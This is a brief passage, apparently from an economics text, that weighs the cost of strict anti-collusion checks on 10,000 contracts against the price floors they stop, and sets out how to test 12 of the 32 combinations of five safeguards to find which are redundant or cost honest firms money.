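Applying the slower and stricter checks to all 10,000 contracts would stop 97 price floors, which saves 388, but lose about 950 depots, worth 9,500 a week. The operator would do better to reserve those checks for contracts between competitors.

Five safeguards can be switched on or off in 32 combinations, but an operator can learn most of what it needs by testing 12: no safeguards, each one alone, each set of four, and all five. If removing a safeguard from the full set changes neither $K$ nor $P$, the others make it redundant. If removing it raises $K$ and leaves $P$ the same, it was only costing honest firms money.
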